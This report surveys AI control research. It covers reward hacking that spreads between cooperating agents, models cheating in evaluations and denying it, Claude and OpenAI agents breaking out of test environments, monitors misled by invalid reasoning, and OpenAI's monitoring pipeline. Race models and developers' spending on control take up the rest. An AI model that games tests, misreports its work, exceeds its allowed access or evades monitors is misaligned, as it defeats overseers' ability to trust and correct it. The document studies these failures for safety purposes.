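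Good behaviour can also break down when models work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, where they could not see any earlier work, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had never seen a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

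These experiments suggest that testing agents one at a time, as many of the tests developers rely on do, can greatly understate how often the same agents would misbehave in a group. Developers increasingly use agents in groups, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were working together. Cheating on a coding task falls far short of resisting human control, but it shows that the behaviour developers trained into a model can depend on what other models are doing.

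### Whether people can detect misbehaviour

People could tolerate imperfect training if they reliably caught the failures. In July 2026 AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted 475 runs of hacking tasks, and the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal all of the cheating either.

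Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This gives a much better measure of how often agents cheat than relying on human inspectors or AI judges, which can both be wrong. However, it detects only the use of planted loopholes, and in real work the dangerous loophole may be one that nobody has thought of.

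Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how hard detection is at scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. An AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 records found three of them in July. The scan missed a set of records that included the fourth break-in, which happened in January and which Anthropic found only in August. A wider search then covered about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as severe. That result is encouraging, but a delay of seven months would be far too long if the system could prevent people from correcting it.

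Motivated reasoning makes detection even harder. Järviniemi and colleagues report that a monitor at Anthropic would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works well when the model writes down a plan to break the rules, but much less well when the model first produces an invalid argument that the rules allow its actions.

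For now, people can avoid some of these problems by limiting what AI systems can do, which Carlsmith distinguishes from shaping what the systems are motivated to do. AISI discovered the July attacks because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its network, and it contained them within about an hour without needing to understand the model's motives. AISI (2026) now insists that test environments should prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. This is sensible with today's models, but it works only as long as people can build barriers that the models cannot get through.

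### Overseeing systems smarter than the overseer

A person who cannot follow a system's work cannot tell good work from a convincing mistake. Researchers are trying to solve this by giving overseers AI assistance, or by finding ways for a strong model to learn the right lesson from a weaker teacher's imperfect judgements. Anthropic's April experiment showed that success with the second approach in a small setting does not always carry over to production training. Some experiments are promising, but no one has shown that any method works when a system is far more capable than its overseers.

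An overseer also needs some way to enforce its judgements. In Vaid's experiments, 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had correctly rejected a teammate's cheat. Many agents that saw the rejected work copied the idea. Catching one agent's failure is of limited use if other agents learn from it how to misbehave.

Interpretability research could help by working out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers, so that people need not trust the model's own account. For example, in 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Researchers can sometimes find and change a relevant part of a model's processing, but finding one part does not show that they have found them all. A model more capable than its overseers might also use concepts that they have no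 name for.

Interpretability has not yet replaced the models' own words in serious investigations. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning and answers to questions. They say they could not have understood the July attack at all without the reasoning, and that it is unclear how to verify either source. The investigation worked because Mythos 5 wrote down a lot of revealing reasoning, which future systems may not do.

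### What assistance games would guarantee

Russell hopes to avoid much of this difficulty by changing what AI systems are designed to do. In the usual design, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. If they leave out something they care about, a more capable machine will pursue the wrong objective more effectively and will have a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it. In his alternative, an assistance game, the machine's job is to satisfy a person's preferences, which only that person knows.

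The machine starts by assigning a probability to each set of preferences the person might have. It updates these probabilities when the person makes a choice, asks for something or tells it to stop. The person can also act to teach the machine, and the machine can take this into account. Russell emphasises that the machine keeps learning about preferences while it works, because if nothing could reduce its uncertainty, this would be equivalent to having a fixed objective that averaged over the possible preferences.

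A simple example shows why such a machine might accept an off switch. The machine is considering an action worth 10 to the person if they want it and −10 if they do not, and it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they want it. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it lets the person decide, and the person always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Letting the person decide is best because they will stop the action exactly when it would do harm.

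The argument does not depend on these numbers. If *U* is the uncertain value of the action to the person, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the expected value when a person who always decides correctly makes the choice, and the right side is the best the machine can do on its own. So the machine never loses by letting the person control the switch, and it gains whenever the person's decision might be better than its own.

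Russell lists two other results. Under certain assumptions about the machine's starting probabilities, the person is on average no worse off for having it. The machine will also generally avoid disturbing things whose value it does not know, and even if it knows nothing about what the person wants, it will take actions that give them more options. Together, these results come much closer to a solution than good behaviour in tests does, because they give reasons to expect a machine to remain correctable however capable it becomes.

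The guarantee weakens when people make mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants the action and *e* the probability that they decide wrongly. Going ahead is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), while waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*). For a machine that would otherwise go ahead, waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so it should defer only while it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine itself.

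A machine that is 60 per cent sure would therefore wait for someone who is wrong up to 40 per cent of the time, while one that is 99 per cent sure would wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. That would be fine if the machine's confidence were always justified. But if its starting probabilities gave no chance to what the person really wants, no evidence could correct them, and it could become confident in the wrong answer. A very capable machine could then still override people within this framework, so the assumptions about the starting probabilities matter a great deal.

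The machine also has to learn from people whose actions are a poor guide to what they want. If it assumed people were perfectly rational, it might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess had wanted to lose. It needs a realistic account of how people think, including how they break large goals into smaller ones. It also needs a way to weigh different people's preferences and to deal with preferences that change. If it dealt with changing preferences badly, it might gradually influence people to want things that are easier to provide.

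In 2022 Russell regarded all of these problems as open, and thought that researchers would need to rebuild the main branches of AI without the assumption of a known objective. His Minecraft example from 2024 showed that the approach could produce a useful assistant in a game, but not how to make a large language model satisfy the conditions of the theorems. Someone would have to prove that the trained network treats people's preferences as uncertain in the right way, which raises again the problem of working out what a network is doing.

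Even a complete technical solution would not control a system whose builder chose not to use it. Russell saw little reason to be optimistic that standards could be enforced against someone who deliberately removed the safeguards.

### How long researchers expect the work to take

There does not seem to be a good estimate of how long it will take to solve control. Surveys have instead asked how hard or important the problem is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave AI researchers a summary of Russell's argument about alignment. Of those who answered, 36 per cent thought the problem harder than other problems in AI and 21 per cent thought it much harder. More than half called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, though they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. These answers cannot be converted into a number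 of years, because other problems in AI have taken anything from months to decades.

Many AI experts know little about alignment research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 66 per cent from universities, 16 per cent from industry and 9 per cent from AI safety. Only 47 per cent said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are hard for people to check. Their expertise in machine learning is more relevant to predicting how quickly capability will grow than to predicting how long control research will take.

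AE Studio asked alignment researchers a question closer to Russell's claim, whether their field was on track to solve alignment before AGI. They most often chose "somewhat disagree", according to *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. This supports Russell's report of what the people he talks to believe, though alignment researchers, like those people, are probably more worried than average.

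*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that general surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that different wordings of a question can produce substantially different answers. A survey about how long solving control will take would be especially sensitive to wording, because "solved" could mean good behaviour in tests or a mathematical guarantee.

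The figures in years come from individuals and small groups, such as the 2022 estimate of about 50 years and MIRI's suggestion that the work could take several generations. The developers who hope to automate the research expect it to go much faster. These estimates differ in both their definition of a solution and their assumed pace of progress, so averaging them would not produce a better one. The specialists' answer is more useful because it directly compares the time needed with the time available, but "somewhat disagree" could mean anything from slight doubt to a strong expectation of finishing years too late.

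## What models of a race predict

Forecasts of the time to solve AI control and the time to loss of control usually take the pace of AI development and the effort on control as given, but competition can change both. A developer that fears being overtaken has reason to build more capable systems sooner, which shortens the time to loss of control, and to move researchers, computing power and AI agents from control to capability, which lengthens the time to solve control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Each country might then have to do work that the two could have shared.

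Suppose that without a race, dangerous AI is 20 years away and control is 15 years away. If a race speeds up capability by a quarter, dangerous AI arrives after 16 years. If the race also takes a fifth of the effort away from control, the 15 years of work take 18 years and nine months. Either change alone would leave a margin of about a year, but with both, control comes two years and nine months too late.

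A race can also make finished control research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that many methods for containing or overseeing AI work only up to some level of capability, so they lose their value if developers race past that level.

The current course includes whatever racing is going on, so an estimate of the gap made today should include some of this damage. Models of a race instead address how much better the gap would be if developers did not compete. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

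### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

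A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and call the stronger team's lead Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety *s*, the weaker one can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of at most *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most that much. If it lets the stronger team win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays only if

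*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the stronger team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. It would lose the race if it took more precautions, and would run a greater risk for no gain if it took fewer.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the stronger team chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If it chose 0.5 instead, the weaker team could win with safety of just under 0.1. It would do so, because its rival's success is worth nothing to it. If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can choose safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

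| Stronger team's lead | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The model contains no dates, but we can add them with one more assumption. Suppose full precautions mean two years of control work, and a team that chooses safety of 0.4 does 40 per cent of it. The winner then finishes 14 months sooner than it would with full precautions and leaves 14 months of control work undone, so the gap is minus 14 months. With enmity of 0.5, the gap is about minus five months.

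### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for any number of teams and for teams that know less about one another. The table applies their formulas to teams whose skill ranges from 0 to 2, so the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
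|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk of disaster because each team will risk more to stop a rival from winning. Adding teams usually raises it too. When skills are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and the average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When skills are unknown, a team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions. But if each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Adding teams can then lower the risk slightly, provided skill matters enough.

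*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. This worsens the gap between the two timelines, because AGI arrives sooner and less safety work is complete when it does.

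More surprisingly, information about skill can only do harm in the case of the two teams in the table. When they know nothing about anyone's skill, both take every precaution, because cutting a few would improve a team's chance of winning only slightly and would add to the risk of disaster whenever it won. If the teams then learn that they are almost equal, each knows that a small cut could decide the race, and they undercut each other until little safety is left. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful, but it was already taking every precaution.

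The finding that information raises risk depends on a rule that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, also lets luck affect who wins. Cutting precautions then gives a less certain advantage, and teams that discover they are far apart in skill compete less. Under those conditions, public knowledge of skill is often safer than private knowledge. The draft also finds that the risk rises if the losers' systems can cause a disaster too, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful. Real AI development involves plenty of luck, so the claim that information raises risk is much less secure than the claim that close races do.

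### The prisoner's dilemma

People who want their country to race often have a simpler model in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present it as a prisoner's dilemma between two actors, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's. The payoffs show only how each actor ranks the outcomes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

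If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think 2 is too high a payoff for a mutual race, because it leaves out catastrophes that would hurt both sides, such as an AI takeover or a nuclear war. They reduce it to 1. This makes the race a worse outcome, but each side still does better by racing, whether the other side holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0).

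They therefore make a second change, reducing the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They argue that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, who could steal the leading model, sabotage the project or stay only slightly behind. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. In the revised table, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races, so an actor with any doubt about its rival would still race.

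The dilemma ends only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Suppose racing alone is worth 2.5, and A thinks that B will race with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *q*) to A, and racing is worth 2.5(1 − *q*) + *q*, so A should hold back if *q* is below one third. Each side now wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, so the problem becomes one of trust.

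*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies when two states would be in this position. In its model, a state can pause, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk. The cost of losing control, *C*, can exceed the value of winning, which is set at 1. In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If one races alone, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 2.3. A government that thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good would therefore not break a mutual pause.

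But if the other state is racing, pausing leaves the 15 per cent risk in place and gives up the chance to win. A mutual pause and a mutual race can then both be stable, a world Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". They also describe worlds in which both states race, both pause, or the leader pauses while the weaker state tries to overtake it. Which world arises depends partly on how far ahead the leader is, and the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are level.

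A mutual pause postpones loss of control while work on control continues, so each year of the pause could improve the gap between the two timelines by up to a year. A mutual race makes the gap worse, even if both governments know that it does.

### When it is rational to race towards ruin

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the end of a race, when a developer could deploy AGI but is not sure that it is safe. Deploying costs *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, and the developer then wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*, whether or not it built the system. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

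leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *πV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

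Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe. A developer would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 20, but the prize must be worth more than 120 to justify the risk. The suicide region lies between these two values. With a prize of 60, the leader can expect to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead. If each side lost 200 in a catastrophe instead, the expected losses would be 80 and 100. Leading would still be better by 20, but the suicide region would run from 20 to 220.

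In this model, therefore, developers would not delay deployment if warned that loss of control would be even worse than people thought, but they might if warned that it was more likely, because a developer wins nothing if its own system fails. If the chance of safety fell from 50 to 10 per cent, the prize would have to be worth more than 100, rather than 20, before any developer preferred to lead.

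The argument relies on the strong assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system straight away. The follower loses 50 only because of that deployment. If both waited, neither would lose anything yet, and they would face better odds later because the chance of safety in Tan's model rises with research time. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way. Racing in the suicide region is therefore rational if the other side will certainly deploy, but two developers can end up racing there simply because each expects the other to deploy.

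A developer's confidence in its own safety work makes this worse. If it thinks its system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance, going first seems to reduce the expected cost of catastrophe by 10 (0.1 × 100). In the example, this reduction covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would rather lead even for a tiny prize. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI could have the strongest reason to hurry. One developer may in fact be safer, but if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

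Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar without assuming that deployment is imminent. In their model, all firms race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. As Wioletta Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

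### How many months a race could cost

Most of these models predict the direction of a race's effect but give no dates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates the effect in months for what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI automates the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, faster labs have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but all labs share the risk of catastrophe. He compares labs that race with labs that follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

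| Arrangement | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs follow a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Three labs follow the best common rule | 69 | 6% |

In this model, a race between three labs shortens the time available by 51 months, both because each lab ignores the harm that its speed may do to the others and because each hopes to take the prize from them. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, takeoff would last 55 months even without a common rule, and the risk would be 12 per cent.

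These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model until its racing labs matched them. The best common rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06 per cent of computing power.

The benefit of delay also depends on what people learn during it. Gan assumes that safety research adds as much knowledge in a month with weak systems as in a month with strong ones. In Gan's model, each year of research at the normal level of effort cuts the danger from a system of given capability by almost two thirds. If safety research taught people nothing, a slower takeoff would only expose them to dangerous systems for longer, and labs would not choose to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The developers' argument that control research needs frontier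 systems falls between these cases. If they are right, the 51 months would bring much less progress on control than Gan assumes.

### If safety helps a developer compete

In Armstrong's model, every precaution slows the developer down. But customers may pay more for an AI agent that does not delete their files, and the developer can spend the extra money on going faster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a race to the bottom can happen even if safety work adds to speed, as long as the same money would add more if the developer spent it on something else.

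We can add this to the model by changing a team's score from *c* − *s* to *c* − *ks*, where *k* is how much each unit of safety lowers the score after counting any help with sales. The weaker team must now cut its safety by Δ/*k* to overtake, and the same reasoning as before gives the winner a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, halving *k* from 1 reduces the risk from 60 to 20 per cent, as halving enmity did. If the help with sales fully offsets the loss in score, *k* is zero and no team has a reason to cut safety.

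This helps the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as whether an agent cheats or breaks things today. But customers have little reason to pay for research on controlling a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Competition could therefore speed up some control work but neglect the part that takes longest, in which case the time needed to solve control would hardly change.

Cheaper or more effective safety can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old speed. But they race harder, and the risk ends up at 66 per cent. Better safety research shortens the time to solve control, but the faster race offsets part of this benefit by shortening the time to loss of control.

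### If a leader can stop and wait

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can change course as they learn more, and a leader could use its lead to work on control. If it is 12 months ahead and needs eight more months of control work, it can pause development, finish the work and still be in front. If it needs 18 months, its rival catches up six months before control is ready. The control work helps only with the leader's own systems unless the rival adopts the same methods.

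*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the formal model that most closely matches the gap. Two firms can each change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of institutions, rises steadily at less than full speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm goes above the threshold.

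In the simplest version, the risk is the same no matter how far a firm is above the threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by 40 per cent, a year of its rival's progress at full speed lowers it by 20 per cent, and safety advances at half that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up about 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, while a firm that slows alone gives up about 20.

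| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What the firms can be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Race, because even joint restraint costs more than it saves |
| About 10% to 20% | Race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above about 20% | Hold back together, because all-out racing is no longer stable |

So a race is not inevitable, even between firms that care only about profit. If they hold back from the start, capability never overtakes control. Faster progress on safety also makes restraint more likely, because the firms give up less growth by advancing capability no faster than safety. In Gan's result, however, better safety makes labs race harder, so whether safety progress speeds up or slows down the firms depends on how they compete.

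A leader's willingness to wait depends on what its rival will do after catching up. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader at the safety threshold slows to the pace of safety progress until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the wait leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short safe period, and its payoff is only about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had never slowed. A leader that expects this still races from the start. A leader also races if safety is too far behind, because the wait would be long and dangerous. Developers may therefore have the least incentive to stop when the gap is most negative.

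The model is probably too optimistic in two ways. In the model, safety advances at the same rate however hard the firms race, so racing never takes people or computing power away from control research. The firms also know exactly where the threshold is, which real developers cannot know.

Multiple rounds alone do not produce restraint. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game that lasts nine rounds on average, and in every round a company earns more by being unsafe. The danger builds over the whole race, but a company that fails loses only its own winnings. A game like this can show how players balance speed against a risk to themselves, but it leaves out the shared disaster that Tan's argument depends on.

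Competitors can also have a reason to go slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Such delays would lengthen the time to loss of control if developers could learn from one another's failures, but not if the first serious failure was permanent.

### If rivals can check on each other

Armstrong's warning is about information on rivals' skill, whereas verification would show developers whether their rivals are keeping to an agreed pace. A developer that can see its rival slow down can safely make its own restraint conditional on the rival's.

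*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, neither will go beyond a certain limit. If each learns that the other has stopped only after a long enough delay, the first to stop falls behind for a long time, and both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop.

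Faster detection can make firms less willing to stop first. If each firm knows that it will soon see the other stop, it may prefer to wait. At intermediate levels of trust, better detection can therefore break an agreement to stop early, though even better detection then restores it.

When developers use AI systems internally before release, an agreement to hold back can be harder to sustain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay before release lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before its rival notices. When the risk of catastrophe is low, no amount of openness is enough to sustain restraint. When the risk is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high, the firms can hold back despite long delays.

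Tan expects verification to work best early in a race. If a leader can see that its rival is years from being ready to deploy, it can spend those years on safety. But if the rival sees that the leader is almost ready, it may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Verification could therefore improve the gap for years and then cause a rush at the end. Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example where each side's loss from a catastrophe is 100, giving the loser of the race about 45 per cent of the prize would eliminate the suicide region. Neither developer would then want to deploy first until the expected benefit outweighed the expected harm to both.

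## Whether competition keeps developers from working on control

If the models of a race are right, competing developers should already be neglecting control, and Russell says they are. In the conversation that Gardels quotes, Russell said that people at AI companies admit they do not know how to solve the control problem and are "not really even working on it", because they have to get the next version out before a competitor beats them. He attributed this to "all the people in the company" but did not name the company or the people, so nobody can check the claim with them.

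Taken literally, Russell's remark is false, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have people working on control. He may have meant that the companies work on the behaviour of today's models and neglect superintelligence, which is largely true, though some of their research is about it. Or he may have meant that they put far too little into control compared with capability. That is probably true as well, but the companies have not published the figures needed to check this.

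### What developers do about today's models

Developers publish a lot of alignment research, including the August study in which Anthropic's AI agents found ways to reduce ten known faults. They also spend money on controlling their own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

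OpenAI then extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

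OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If the monitored models used a hypothetical 30 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would use the equivalent of 6 per cent of the total. Constantin also reports that the monitoring was not running on the model that broke out in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

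OpenAI is the main source for all this and has an interest in appearing careful, but the conclusion that it does some work on control doesn't depend on its exact figures. But most of this work responds to failures that have already happened. Earlier in July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another case, in which staff using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Mowshowitz commented that this approach can work if it leads a developer to the underlying problem, but is very dangerous if the developer only patches each new fault.

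### Whether anyone is working on superintelligence

Two Anthropic researchers have publicly confirmed the first half of Russell's remark, that the companies do not know how to solve the problem. They were responding to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public criticism of the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

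This is strong evidence about the state of the research, because both men work on the problem and neither had anything obvious to gain by embarrassing his employer. It is much weaker evidence for the second half of Russell's remark, because people can work on a problem without having a plan to solve it, as thousands of cancer researchers do. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Anthropic's April experiment, in which a weak model taught a stronger one, was a direct attempt to study how people could supervise AI smarter than themselves.

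It is hard to say how much of this work there is, partly because developers hope that more powerful AI will make later AI safe. According to Nolan, Pachocki repeated this hope in September but also called a race towards self-improving AI risky. A company that believes this can count almost any work on a stronger model as a step towards controlling superintelligence, while someone who doubts it would count the same work as capability research and conclude that the company does very little about superintelligence.

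OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence, as other safety-critical industries do. OpenAI acknowledges that this is still an aspiration.

### The Superalignment pledge

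In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

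This is the best single piece of evidence for Russell's view because it concerns long-term control research and a resource that products also needed. It is still incomplete, because Fortune relied on unnamed sources, Leike was on the losing side of the dispute, and OpenAI has not published an account of what the team received. The episode is also more than two years old, and one broken promise does not show how other companies behave.

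The pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the share spent on superintelligence would be less than a fifth today. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's spending on computing power triples each year. If the computing power itself had grown that fast since July 2023, the total would be 27 times as large after three years, and the promised fifth would be about 0.7 per cent of it.

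OpenAI moved the team's work into its other research groups. In August 2026 it said it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but gave no amount. The 20 per cent it now spends on monitoring current models does not replace the old pledge, which was for research on later ones.

### How much effort goes into control

Outsiders would learn most from the share of computing power each company gives to control research. METR was going to check this share at Anthropic, but the company dropped that part of the work. The remaining figures are much less direct.

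Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose in a year from 17 to 31 per cent of the roles Anthropic advertised, and from 18 to 28 per cent of those OpenAI advertised. This suggests both companies are trying hard to win customers, but it does not show they are cutting control research, since a company can hire salespeople and alignment researchers at the same time. Epoch AI also warns that one advertisement may lead to several hires or none.

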